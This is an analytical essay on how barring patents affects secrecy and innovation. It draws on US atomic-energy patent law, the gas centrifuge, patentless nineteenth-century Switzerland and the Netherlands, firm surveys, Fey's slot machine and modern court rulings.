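Congress could have kept relying on secrecy orders. Newman and Miller thought these inadequate because an order only postponed the patent, and because they presumed that the 1940 law covered only applications filed in wartime. The gap in coverage was smaller than they feared. Gross notes that the wartime power lasted until 1952, and by then the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 had made secrecy orders available in peacetime.

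Permanently secret patents would have worked much worse, and according to Newman and Miller, Congress never seriously considered them. They would have caused trouble in court, and a company cannot know how to avoid infringing a patent it is forbidden to read.

The 1951 Act achieved much the same secrecy without this problem, because only the application is secret and officials can renew the secrecy order for decades. In September 1945 the bomb project filed an application for James Brusie's method of checking how far a corrosive gas had damaged nickel. The method probably came from work on uranium enrichment. The government kept the application secret until September 2003, and the patent office granted the patent in July 2004, after Brusie had died.

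If the 1951 Act could keep an invention secret for 58 years, the bar added little to secrecy. The bar did ensure that an invention useful only in atomic weapons would never get a patent, even after declassification. But applicants could avoid it by describing the invention more generally. Wellerstein found a pressure switch from the first atomic bombs in a patent that describes it as suitable for any airborne bomb. The government applied for that patent in January 1946 and received it in December 1967. The patent for a fast electrical switch from the Nagasaki bomb, also described in general terms, took from November 1945 to May 1976.

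These two switches are the best evidence of what would have happened without the bar. It did not block either invention, yet neither appeared in a published patent for more than 20 years. The government controlled both applications, so the two cases don't show how a private inventor would have behaved. A private inventor might have been more eager to publish, but would have faced the same Restricted Data rules.

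### Disclosure to the state

With weapons patents barred, the government relied on the duty to report such inventions to the Atomic Energy Commission. Under the present law, an inventor has 180 days to report, starting when he first has reason to believe that the invention is useful in producing or using nuclear material.

The duty required inventors to disclose their inventions to the state instead of the public. The Commission could pass an invention to its own laboratories, but outside engineers could not learn from it or improve on it. An inventor who privately kept the invention secret would have kept it from the government as well.

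The duty to disclose inventions was easiest to enforce against people who had other reasons to disclose them. Government contractors already had to disclose their inventions, and anyone who wanted an award had to describe the invention to claim one. But the Commission could hardly pursue a lone inventor it had never heard of.

### How well the secrecy held

The government itself disclosed a good deal. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released a technical history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report satisfied some public curiosity and showed project scientists how much they could safely say. It barely mentioned plutonium chemistry, and the only bomb design it described was the "obvious method" of shooting one piece of material into another.

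*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to show how little such omissions protected. They had worked on radar during the war, not on the bomb, so they had never promised to keep its secrets. In the autumn of 1945 they gave each other seminars based on the Smyth Report and the scientific literature, and early in 1946 they submitted a book based on them to a publisher. One chapter proposed setting off a bomb by implosion, squeezing the core inwards from all sides. The Nagasaki bomb had worked that way, and officials treated even the word "implosion" as taboo.

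The publisher's reviewers warned that parts of the book were probably secret, so the authors sent it to the War Department. An official accused them of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, who led the group, replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary and that their figure for plutonium production came from the *New York Times*. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, advised against commenting, because asking for specific cuts would confirm which guesses were right. Groves still insisted on removing the section. The authors gave way after the War Department threatened to tell their publisher that it objected.

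The book finally appeared in late 1948 without the section, and hardly anyone noticed it. Nine Americans had cooperated with the secrecy, but the Soviet Union had already learned about implosion from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and used it in its first test in August 1949. The US government declassified the idea in 1951 to use it as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were accused of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

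In 1979 the government obtained a temporary injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an activist's account of how the hydrogen bomb works. The appeal judges seemed to doubt that an account he had assembled from readily available information could be secret, and the government dropped the case before they ruled.

### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

In Wellerstein's account, secrecy did more to create institutions than to contain knowledge. In Grace (2014), *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he says Szilard's campaign had only modest success, since it failed to stop the French from publishing. But it got physicists used to security review, and their system gradually became the military secrecy of the bomb project. The people who built it expected it to be temporary. In his dissertation, Wellerstein (2009) argues that beliefs about whether secrecy works depended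 on historical circumstances and were not determined by the technology.

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb thought in 1945 that there was "no secret to be kept". They thought Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would delay them only slightly, while American research would suffer from the lack of open discussion. According to Quist, secrecy had already significantly delayed the bomb project at least once, through the wartime rule that people should know only what their own jobs required.

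Groves disagreed and thought a potential enemy should have to work out implosion for itself. The strongest evidence for his view comes from cases where secrets got out. The French paper of April 1939 helped to start official programmes in Britain and Germany, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. If they are right, secrecy without leaks would have usefully delayed the first Soviet bomb by about that long, but it would not have secured a lasting monopoly.

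How much a secret delays a rival also depends on whether it slows the step that takes longest. Suppose a country needs four years to produce enough plutonium and two years to design a bomb, and does both at once (the figures are invented). Secrecy that doubles the design time to four years doesn't delay the bomb, but secrecy that adds a year to plutonium production delays it by a year. Britain's experience fits this. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much about the design, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

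Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in the details of the bombs' construction and the manufacturing processes. He thought the underlying science was not worth hiding. Patent applications have to contain the kind of detail he wanted to protect. The 2,100 applications in the vault would have helped a foreign programme far more than the Philadelphia manuscript would have.

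## What happened where private firms wanted to work on sensitive nuclear technology?

Civil nuclear power is a better test of patent incentives than the bomb, because private companies were ready to spend their own money on it and hoped to sell to private customers. The patent rules also changed in 1954. From 1946 until then, nobody could patent a method useful only for producing enriched uranium or plutonium, even as reactor fuel. Congress then allowed such patents again, but in the same Act it let private companies into the industry, so any growth in private work after 1954 has at least two possible causes.

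### Eight years as contractors

Until 1954 private companies could not own nuclear material, reactors or plants for producing fuel, but many worked under contract for the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise*, a speech he gave as US Attorney General, Brownell (1957) described how these companies had built up scientific staffs, secret data and extensive know-how through this work.

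The absence of private enrichment plants in those years is not evidence about the effect of patents, because even a company with a perfect patent on an enrichment process would have had no uranium to enrich and no right to build a plant.

Some inventors seem to have applied for patents despite the 1946 bar. The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* gave applicants a year to revive applications that the patent office had refused because of the bar, and let them keep their original filing dates. Congress probably wouldn't have written this clause if there had been no such applications. But the clause doesn't show how many there were, and some may have been filed before the bar.

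Marks, a former general counsel of the Commission, reported in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that electric utilities and other industrial firms were enthusiastic about nuclear work if they could do it as private businesses and not as "hired hands of the Government". According to Marks, they wanted to own nuclear power plants, to own or lease nuclear material, and to patent their inventions. Patents clearly mattered to them, but they could not have had a business at all without the other two rights.

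### What Congress changed in 1954

President Eisenhower asked Congress to revise the law in February 1954. He wanted to end the prohibitions on private nuclear development, share more secret data and cooperate more with other countries. British and Soviet progress on commercial nuclear power added to the pressure for change.

On patents, Eisenhower worried more about giving a few companies too much power than about weak incentives. The existing contractors had a head start at public expense, and he feared they would "build a patent monopoly" and shut out everyone else. He proposed that for a limited period the Commission should be able to make patent owners license their inventions, and he hoped enough companies would enter within five years to make this unnecessary. Others, including the chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, objected that any weakening of patent rights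 would hold the technology back.

The resulting law was a compromise:

| | Under the 1946 Act | After 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents on producing nuclear material | None | Available |
| Patents on civil uses | Subject to compulsory licences | Subject to compulsory licences |
| Private reactors and fuel plants | Forbidden | Allowed with a licence |
| Nuclear material | Government-owned | Government-owned, but available to licensed users |
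| Secret technical data | For contractors | For any company with a permit |

The restored patent was weaker than an ordinary one. If an invention was of "primary importance" to atomic energy and its owner refused to license it on reasonable terms, the Commission could hold a hearing and grant the licence itself, though the owner still received a royalty. Commission officials pointed out that such an owner lost only the power to get a court order stopping the use.

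Two other sections probably reduced the value of patents more. One gave the Commission a claim to its contractors' inventions and to anything useful in atomic energy that someone invented under any "other relationship" with it, even if it had paid nothing. The other made knowledge inside the secret government programme count against a patent. If an engineer at a private company devised a new control rod in 1956, and a government laboratory had secretly used the same design in 1950, the company could not get a patent, even though its engineer had no way of knowing about the earlier design.

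### Why 1954 is a poor experiment

The model at the beginning of this report assumed that the inventor may lawfully do the work, but private nuclear plants were illegal before 1954. Suppose two projects each cost 10 and would earn 15 with a patent (invented figures). Without a patent, the first would still earn 12 if kept secret, and the second only 7.

| Rules | Project earning 12 in secrecy | Project earning 7 in secrecy |
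|---|---|---|
| No patents, no private plants | Impossible | Impossible |
| Patents, but no private plants | Impossible | Impossible |
| Private plants, but no patents | Secret, gain of 2 | Dropped |
| Private plants and patents | Patent, gain of 5 | Patent, gain of 5 |

Before the 1954 Act, companies could neither patent methods useful only for producing nuclear material nor build plants to use them. On paper, the Act allowed both at once. Suppose one project had needed only permission to build and another had also needed a patent. If both had then gone ahead, an observer could have credited patents with both. Inventors could already patent civil uses of reactors, so the main change for reactor companies was permission to build. To measure what patents contributed, we would need a case in which companies may build plants but can't patent anything.

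Other government policies also made private investment more attractive, regardless of patent law, which further complicates the comparison. The government kept paying for most reactor research. In 1957 it limited the industry's liability for nuclear accidents and promised $500 million of cover on top of private insurance. In 1964 Congress let companies own nuclear material.

### What private investment and patenting followed

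Interest grew quickly after 1954, but private research did not. By the end of 1956 the Commission had given more than 1,000 people and firms permits to see secret technical information. Brownell nevertheless described the whole field, apart from the use of radioisotopes, as "still completely experimental".

Ten years after the Act, the industry was still small. In 1964 Commission member James Ramey told Congress that only about two of the seven equipment companies were doing really well. As late as 1969 Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee, said that the government was spending practically all the money on research and development. *Incentives & Awards* reproduces much of the congressional testimony on the subject.

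Private firms made their large commitments later. By 1973 the United States had 29 nuclear power plants, which made up less than 5 percent of its generating capacity, and companies were planning many more. By about 1976, according to *Incentives & Awards*, private firms had taken over research on power reactors, except for naval reactors and fast breeders (reactors meant to produce more fuel than they use).

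Private research increased only once the technology was well known and the government had taken on much of the early cost and risk. If the old patent rules had been the main obstacle, research should have increased soon after they changed in 1954. This suggests that cost and uncertainty held companies back more than patent law did. It doesn't prove that patents were unimportant, since a company might have needed ten years to turn a patented idea into a reactor.

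Most of the important patents belonged to the government. In 1964 the Commission held about 3,300 patents and offered American companies free, non-exclusive licences to all of them. It had issued more than 1,000 licences, mostly to small firms. Holifield supposed that privately owned patents covered only secondary matters. In 1959 a Commission official had said that no one eligible to seek a compulsory licence believed any privately owned patent was of primary importance.

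This is the closest that reactors came to the third row of the table. No company could use a patent to keep competitors from using the government's technology, yet companies built businesses on it. However, they could still patent their own improvements, and taxpayers had paid for the underlying technology. When Holifield asked whether the free licences had sped up or impeded the technology, the Commission's patent counsel, Roland Anderson, answered that wide dissemination had accelerated dissemination, which does little to settle the question.

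Industry representatives and patent lawyers continued to oppose compulsory licensing. In 1964 one letter to the committee argued that the Commission's power to require licenses discouraged private enterprise, and that abolishing it would bring more private money into research. None of the private witnesses who testified in person discussed the power. The Commission had not used it by then, and Congress kept renewing it every five years, most recently in 1974, without any obvious harm to investment. This tests the incentive argument only weakly, because companies may reasonably have ignored a power that the Commission never used.

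The companies were more concerned about who owned inventions made under government contracts. At a meeting with the Commission in April 1958, most of their comments dealt with other parts of the patent chapter, particularly the rule on ownership. Companies gained experience and money from government contracts, but could lose the patents on what they invented under them.

Contractors could keep some of their advantage by keeping their know-how secret. In the 1964 hearings Congressman Bates described a firm that had won a contract because its own spending had made it the leader in its field. The Commission wanted the results open to everyone, but the firm thought it should keep its advantage. Anderson replied that government agencies generally tried to respect the know-how a contractor brought with it. If the firm had not patented a process, and the finished product didn't reveal it, the firm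 would still have that know-how after the contract ended.

### The gas centrifuge

Uranium enrichment was different because the government kept private companies out of it long after it allowed patents again. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and the reactors of the time needed fuel with 2 to 4 percent. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form at very high speed, so that the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, can be drawn off nearer the centre. A plant needs many centrifuges in series, and it can keep enriching the uranium until it is suitable for a bomb.

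The wartime bomb project had abandoned centrifuges because they kept breaking down. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, a simple and reliable design later came from the Soviet Union. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on the Soviet programme as a prisoner, described it to American officials in 1957. The Commission hired him the next year to reproduce it at the University of Virginia.

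His success alarmed the Commission. Its contractor Union Carbide concluded in 1960 that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. It would need only about four megawatts of power, whereas the existing method, gaseous diffusion, needed hundreds or thousands. Union Carbide then began building centrifuges itself, and within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had a group of connected machines working.

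Under the 1954 Act an inventor could in principle patent a better centrifuge, because the ban on patents now covered only weapons. But centrifuge data were Restricted Data unless the Commission released them, and the patent office had to tell the Commission about any application in the field. Officials could therefore use the secrecy rules to hold up a private inventor's application.

The Commission also went beyond secrecy and prohibited private companies from working on enrichment technology. In their 1973 article *Supplying enriched uranium*, Abajian and Fishman reported that Zippe's June 1960 report was still the last unclassified American publication on centrifuges. Both men worked for Electro-Nucleonics, a company that hoped to profit from centrifuges, so they had an interest in a more open policy. A nuclear industry representative complained to Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman,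 that suppressing industrial centrifuge work was contrary to the American way of doing business.

This case fits the second row of the table, since the statute allowed patents but companies could not do the work. As expected under the model, private American work stopped or never started, and restoring patents in 1954 had made no difference. The match is imperfect because the secrecy rules would have held up any centrifuge patent, but even a published patent would not have given a company permission to enrich uranium.

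Work on centrifuges continued in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, the Commission paid contractors, including Union Carbide and later Electro-Nucleonics, to develop them in secret, and by 1973 it was spending about $20 million a year. In West Germany, private parties who wanted to sell the technology had done almost all the early work, and in 1960 the Commission's experts judged the West German programme the most complete in the world. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their research in 1970. In 1973 they had three pilot plants under construction and expected them all to be running by late 1974, probably with more than 10,000 machines. The first American pilot plant was not due to start until the 1975 budget year.

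The ban on private work may be only part of the reason for the American delay. General Electric estimated in 1960 that the United States could have a competitive centrifuge plant in five years, but the Commission seems to have chosen a smaller programme than the $2 million a year some of its staff wanted. It also needed centrifuges less than the Europeans did, because it already owned three diffusion plants that had cost about $2 billion. Private companies might have moved faster, but they would have been competing with a government supplier that had already paid for its plants.

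### After the ban

Around 1971 the Commission reversed its policy and invited private companies to take over building new enrichment plants. It gave seven of them, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, access to its secret technology and let them do their own research. By August 1973 none had offered to build a plant.

Abajian and Fishman described the obstacles to private investment in uranium enrichment, and patents were not among them. A diffusion plant would cost about $1 billion, plus about $700 million for the power station to run it. A centrifuge plant could start much smaller and might produce enrichment more cheaply, at $30 to $40 a unit compared with $40 to $43, but nobody had operated one on a large scale. Investors also faced antitrust reviews and competition from subsidized foreign firms and the government's own plants.

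The Commission had still not released detailed cost figures, and Abajian and Fishman thought this was one reason companies had not planned seriously. They asked the government at least to publish the economics of both methods, so that companies could discuss financing with investors who were not allowed to see the secret data. Secrecy discouraged private investment even after the government had started to encourage it, and a patent would have reassured those investors only if they had been able to read it.

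According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, enrichment was the only part of the American nuclear fuel cycle still in government hands in 1992, when Congress created a public corporation to run it commercially and then sell it. Private firms needed permission to do enrichment work, but for more than 20 years permission alone was not enough to move enrichment into private hands.

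### Controls that stopped at the border

Commission officials recognized in 1960 that American classification would achieve little if German companies published the same technology or sold the machines. Brazil had already bought several. The officials thought 20 to 30 countries besides the United States and West Germany had the skills to develop centrifuges.

US officials considered asking the Germans and Dutch to classify their centrifuge work, controlling centrifuge exports, inspecting the uranium trade, and having the companies themselves adopt informal restrictions. The State Department's atomic adviser, Philip Farley, expected the Germans to resist classification because it might make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. In the National Security Archive's account of these discussions, nobody suggested withholding patents.

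The negotiations also drew attention to the technology they were meant to hide. According to another National Security Archive collection, a front-page *New York Times* story of 11 October 1960, based partly on leaks from the talks, helped make the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. The Europeans later kept their more advanced designs secret but went on building plants.

In 1964 Union Carbide tried to estimate the value of American secrecy. It thought that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, but only five if it had some technical knowledge of American work. For a country with limited industry, the estimates were about nine and seven years. These were a contractor's guesses, but they suggest that secrecy could delay a new nuclear power by two or three years.

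In the mid-1970s a Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, stole centrifuge blueprints from the Dutch plant at Almelo. Pakistan bought the equipment it needed from several suppliers and set up a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta within a few years. Khan later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

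## What do inventors do in fields where no patent can be had?

Nuclear companies lacked permission to build in the same years that they lacked patents, so their history can't show the effect of patents alone. Nineteenth-century Switzerland is a much better test, because anyone there could make and sell a new watch or loom but nobody could patent one.

### Countries without patent laws

A country without patents leaves no patent records to count. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, got round this by using the catalogues of two world's fairs, one held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and the other in Philadelphia 25 years later. The catalogues list new products whether or not anyone had patented them. Committees chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, admitting fewer than a third of the applicants, and juries gave medals to the best. Moser sorted 32,952 exhibits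 by country and industry. (The article she later published under the same title, Moser (2005), uses close to 15,000.)

Her main comparison covers northern Europe. Switzerland had no patents at the time of either fair. Denmark had almost none in 1851, and the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869. Patenting abroad was prohibitively expensive, and nearly every country discriminated against foreign applicants, so inventors depended heavily on patent law at home.

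The exhibits from these countries suggest that inventors did not need patents. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to London, more than any other visiting country except Belgium, which sent 117. Denmark sent 37, the median. Swiss exhibitors also won the third-highest number of top medals per head. Across all the countries, Moser found almost no correlation between how long a country's patents lasted and its number of exhibits per head.

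She finds no evidence that patent laws raised the amount of innovation. I would not conclude from this that patents made no difference, because the three countries without them were all small. In her simplest regression, these countries sent fewer exhibits than countries with long patent terms, and the gap closed only when she controlled for other characteristics such as population. With so few countries, it is hard to separate the effect of small size from the effect of having no patents.

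These countries could also copy foreign inventions freely, which Moser thinks may have made up for weaker incentives at home. A country that already leads a field has much less to copy, and if every country barred patents on the same technology, there would be fewer inventions to copy.

Patent laws had a clearer effect on what people invented. The table gives the shares of exhibits that Moser's regressions predict:

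| Industry and year | Countries without patents | Countries with patents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | about 2% | about 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | about 25% | nearly 16% |

Scientific instruments, a category that included watches, were hard to copy. Twelve German experts tried and failed to reconstruct the watch springs of F. Lutz, a Swiss exhibitor. From 1823 to 1840, one group of Swiss watchmakers kept to an agreement to take no apprentices in order to protect a mechanism for sounding the minutes. Machines were easier to copy because a buyer could often take them apart. Machinery made up a smaller share of exhibits from countries without patents, and British exhibitors, who could choose whether to patent, patented almost 39 percent of their manufacturing machines but less than 9 percent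 of their instruments.

A larger share for instruments doesn't prove that inventors changed fields, because the share would also rise if a country lost most of its machine inventors. The Swiss totals are evidence against such a loss in Switzerland. About 27 percent of Swiss exhibits in 1851 were instruments, or roughly 30 per million inhabitants. That leaves about 80 other exhibits per million, more than twice the median country's total for exhibits of all kinds. Denmark had no such surplus, so it is harder to rule out that some Danish machinery was never invented.

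The lack of patents cannot fully explain Swiss watchmaking either. Moser points out that the industry struggled until the second quarter of the century, when it became prominent, so its success was not just an old tradition. But Switzerland also had no patent law while the industry was struggling. By the 1880s, industry was also influencing patent law. Swiss chemical and textile firms opposed patents so they could keep using foreign processes, and when Switzerland finally adopted a patent law, it left out dyeing and chemical processes.

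### What the Dutch did after abolishing patents

The Dutch case is closer to an experiment, because the free-trade party got the patent law abolished for political reasons. Food processing rose from 11 percent of Dutch exhibits in 1851 to between 33 and 37 percent in 1876 (Moser gives three slightly different figures).

Food's share also rose in countries that kept their patents, by about 12 percentage points, compared with 22 to 26 in the Netherlands. So roughly half of the Dutch increase would probably have happened anyway. Proportionally, the Dutch share grew less, roughly tripling while the share in countries with patents roughly quadrupled. The Netherlands had also abolished patents only seven years before the Philadelphia fair. I think the Dutch figures only weakly support the idea that inventors moved into food because they could no longer get patents. The contrast in instruments is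 stronger, although it comes from countries that had never had much of a patent system to abolish.

The history of margarine shows the mechanism more clearly. A French chemist, Mège Mouriès, patented it in France in 1869 and, believing he was protected, willingly explained how to make it. Two Dutch firms, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began manufacturing it in 1871. Van den Bergh later developed a less unpleasant version and kept the method secret. Jurgens tried chemical analysis and sought information from Van den Bergh's workers, but still had not worked out the method by 1905.

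The absence of Dutch patents therefore helped the original invention spread, because the inventor had already disclosed it, but gave Van den Bergh a reason to hide the improvement.

German evidence suggests that the details of patent law can affect the amount of innovation as well as its direction. Donges and Selgert (2021) also counted world's fair exhibits, and found a statistically significant increase after the adoption of the Prussian patent law. They attribute the increase to more competition and wider diffusion of knowledge. They compared patent regimes with each other, so their result doesn't contradict Moser's finding about countries without patents.

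### How chemists lost their secrets

Even where patents were available, most inventors did not use them. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, studied more than 8,000 British and American exhibits from fairs between 1851 and 1915. In 1851, 89 percent of the British exhibits had no patent. Differences between British and American patent law had no visible effect on inventors' decisions to patent. Those decisions depended most on the industry, and inventors were most likely to use patents where rivals could easily reverse engineer the product.

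During the period, advances in chemistry such as the publication of the periodic table made chemical secrets easier to uncover, so secrecy became less effective. To remove trends common to all industries, Moser compared the change in patenting among chemical inventions with the change in other industries. She found that chemists had shifted significantly towards patents.

No government had barred these chemists from patenting, so the study shows how they chose between patents and secrecy, not what they would have done without patents. But it does suggest that a patent bar can become more damaging over time. Chemists could often have relied on secrecy in 1851, but many could not by the end of the century, when a bar would have stopped more of their projects or pushed them into work that was still hard to analyse. Legislators may therefore find that a bar which merely drives work into secrecy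 for the first ten years later stops or redirects some of it.

Moser also found that high-quality exhibits were more likely to have patents, so the 89 percent figure probably overstates the share of important inventions that went unpatented. This finding fits poorly with the survey of small European firms in which patenting fell off for the largest innovations. The two results may not conflict, because a Victorian jury's medals and a firm's opinion of its own products measure importance differently, but neither justifies a general rule that inventors hide their best work.

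### What firms say they rely on

Surveys of modern firms cover many more ways of making money from an invention. In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of 3,240 American manufacturers' research laboratories and received 1,478 replies, as reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). They asked the managers to give the percentage of innovations for which each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage.

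For new products, secrecy and lead time (being first to market) scored highest, each at just over 50 percent, and patents scored lowest among the main methods. Secrecy ranked first in 17 industries, lead time in 13, and patents in none. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy was clearly the strongest method.

Patents were much more effective in some industries than in others. Managers in drugs and medical equipment considered them effective for more than half of their new products. Among firms with sales of at least half a billion dollars, Cohen and colleagues found that patents ranked first in several industries, including drugs and car parts. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time.

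The simple model of the inventor's choice included only patents, secrecy and government contracts. It left out lead time, the head start an inventor has before rivals copy the product, which a patent bar doesn't remove. Suppose a product costs 10 to develop and earns 6 a year until a rival copies it, then almost nothing (invented figures). The inventor will go ahead without a patent if copying takes two years, because the product earns 12, but will drop the project if copying takes one year, because it earns only 6. If the product will be obsolete in two years, a 20-year patent adds nothing to a two-year head start. A patent bar may therefore change very little in a fast-moving field, even when everybody can see how the product works.

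These rankings can mislead. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, a firm might use patents to protect only a tenth of its innovations, but that tenth could bring in most of its profits. They also warn that firms aren't entirely free to choose how they protect their innovations, because which methods work depends partly on the technology. The fact that secrecy works well for a semiconductor manufacturer doesn't mean a drug company that lost its patents could use it to protect a pill.

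Their review of earlier research includes a more direct test, a survey Edwin Mansfield published in 1986 on how the absence of patents would affect firms' innovative efforts. For a majority of firms in most industries, it would have had little or no effect. Pharmaceuticals were a clear exception. Mansfield's respondents had never worked without patents, but he asked them the question that matters for a patent bar.

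Secrecy doesn't necessarily decline when patents get stronger, either. American courts strengthened patent rights during the 1980s, and Cohen and colleagues compared their 1994 survey with a similar one from 1983. Across 33 matching industries, the number in which secrecy ranked first or second as a way to protect new products rose from none to 24. For patents, the number rose only from seven to 12. The comparison covers only large firms, and the two surveys worded their questions differently. Cohen and colleagues don't know why secrecy grew so much.

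When firms explained why they had not patented a recent invention, 24 percent gave disclosure as their most important reason. A chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away."

Newer data cover firms outside manufacturing too. Mezzanotti and Simcoe used a government survey of more than 40,000 American firms a year. This table gives the percentage of surveyed firms in each sector that called a method at least somewhat important:

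| Sector | Patents | Trade secrets | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | about 70 | 76 | 50 |
| Information technology | 44 | 67 | 59 |
| Other manufacturing | 36 | 58 | 37 |
| Retail and wholesale | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| Everything else | 11 | 25 | 25 |

The life-science firms place the most value on both patents and trade secrets. Firms that value one kind of protection generally value the others, which suggests that many use patents and secrets together. For example, a company might patent a drug and keep the best way of manufacturing it secret. In that case, barring the patent would remove part of the company's protection and might make the secret less valuable, rather than simply moving the whole invention into secrecy.

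The survey also gives some reason to doubt that start-ups have the most to lose without patents. A firm's age made almost no difference: about 25 percent of firms no more than two years old considered patents very important, the same share as among firms over 30 years old. Size mattered a lot. Among firms with sales above $1 billion, 69 percent called patents at least somewhat important, compared with 24 percent of those with sales below $10 million. But the survey measured how much firms value patents, not which firms would close without them. A large firm that values its patents might easily survive without them, while the minority of small firms that value theirs may have nothing else to show an investor.

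### Charles Fey's slot machine

American courts long refused to uphold patents on gambling machines because they held that a gambling device didn't meet patent law's requirement that an invention be "useful." Charles Fey, a San Francisco mechanic, built a three-reel machine with automatic cash payouts in 1898, then the more famous Liberty Bell in 1899.

According to the Cypress Lawn Heritage Foundation, Fey couldn't patent his Liberty Bell slot machine because gambling was technically illegal in California. The collectors' website penny-arcade.info, in *the mills collection*, says instead that Fey never patented any of his machines and that the government began refusing slot-machine patents only later. Some makers of similar devices did claim patents. For example, the SFO Museum describes a coin-operated cigar-selling machine from the period with a prominent patent warning on its cabinet.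 Fey may therefore have been refused a patent or may have assumed that applying was pointless.

Either way, he tried to keep control of the machines by placing them in saloons for half the takings and refusing to sell them or the right to make them. According to the collector's history *Invention in San Francisco*, a competitor's best way to copy one was to steal it. In 1905 a Liberty Bell turned up at the Chicago factory of the Mills Novelty Company. (In the penny-arcade.info version, Mills took one from a San Francisco bar in 1906 and dismantled it.) Mills was soon selling its own Liberty Bell, and Caille Brothers of Detroit followed.

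Twelve experts couldn't reproduce the Swiss watch spring with the finished product in front of them, but Mills needed only one slot machine to copy Fey's. Fey's arrangement worked for about six years because he controlled access to the mechanism, and it failed when somebody else got hold of it.

The lack of a patent didn't stop Fey from inventing the machine, and it probably helped the machine spread. He couldn't build enough of them in his small shop to meet demand. With a valid patent, he could have sued the large manufacturers Mills and Caille or charged them for a license, but without one, they were free to supply the market. Withholding patents to reduce gambling would therefore not have worked in this case.

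Laws against gambling had more effect on the business. San Francisco banned slot machines in 1909. The next year Mills added a mechanism that offered the player a piece of gum for each nickel, so that the machine could pass as a vending machine. Few players took the gum, which was poor. Marshall Fey (2005), in *Cherry, Cherry, Cherry*, calls the gum mechanism perhaps the most successful of many tricks for evading the gambling laws.

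Fey is only one inventor, and he is known because his machine succeeded. His story comes mainly from collectors, who disagree about dates. It shows that withholding a patent can fail to suppress an invention, but not how often that happens.

### When courts withdraw patents

Inventors in some modern fields lost patent protection they once had when the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed what is patentable between 2012 and 2014. In *Mayo* (2012), it rejected a patent on adjusting a drug dose according to the level of the drug's breakdown products in the blood, because the patent in effect claimed a law of nature. In *Myriad* (2013), it held that nobody can patent a natural DNA sequence merely by isolating it, although synthetic DNA remained patentable. In *Alice* (2014), it held that an abstract idea doesn't become patentable just because an ordinary computer carries it out.

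These rulings are a messier test than Swiss law because they narrowed patent protection without abolishing it, lawyers could sometimes rewrite a rejected claim, and companies couldn't be sure which of their existing patents would survive. If investment in a field fell afterwards, uncertainty might have contributed along with the loss of protection. A bar on a clearly defined class of inventions would cause less uncertainty.

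The survey figures suggest that software companies had more alternatives to patents than diagnostics companies did. A software company can keep its source code secret, claim copyright in it and release new versions faster than rivals can copy the old one. The relationship between a blood measurement and the right dose is much harder to protect, because doctors want published evidence before they rely on a test, and once the relationship is public, any competent laboratory can use it. A company can still hide a complicated formula that combines dozens of measurements into one score. Based on how these products work, rather than on measured effects, I expect the loss of patents to suppress simple diagnostic tests and favour tests with hidden formulas, and to change software research less than diagnostics research.

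Myriad Genetics sold tests for variants of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Interpreting a rare variant requires data on other patients who have it. Myriad largely stopped adding its results to a public database around 2004, about nine years before the US Supreme Court ruled against it in a case over its gene patents. The ruling therefore doesn't explain why Myriad began withholding data, although the company is often cited as an example of replacing patents with secrecy.

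Myriad's patents had helped create its secret database. They let Myriad keep rival laboratories out of the American market, so it received most American patients' results and built up a collection that nobody else could match. When the Court ruled in June 2013, competitors announced their own tests within days, but Myriad's data stayed private. The ruling may have made the database more valuable to Myriad, but it can't have caused the secrecy policy, which was already in place.

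Europe bars some patents on moral grounds. In *Brüstle* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an invention is unpatentable if it requires the prior destruction of human embryos. Greenpeace had challenged a patent held by Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, on nerve-cell precursors derived from embryonic stem cells. The court ruled only on patentability, and national laws continued to determine whether scientists could do the research.

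Several things would have softened the effect on research. Public money paid for much of the work, and a European company could still seek patents in the United States, an option that Swiss watchmakers in 1851 did not realistically have. By 2007, scientists had also made human cells with similar abilities by reprogramming adult cells, which destroys no embryos. This gave researchers a reason to leave embryonic cells before the court ruled, so a later move towards reprogrammed cells is not good evidence that the patent bar redirected them.

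### Which outcome to expect

The historical cases sort roughly as follows:

| Case | Could rivals copy the finished product? | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss instruments | Rarely | Invention continued, often in secret |
| Machinery in patentless countries | Often | Some redirected, some possibly suppressed |
| Dutch food processing | Often not | Partly redirected, weak evidence |
| Van den Bergh's margarine | No | Kept secret |
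| Fey's slot machine | Yes, from one machine | Invented anyway, then copied |
| Myriad's data | No | Already secret |

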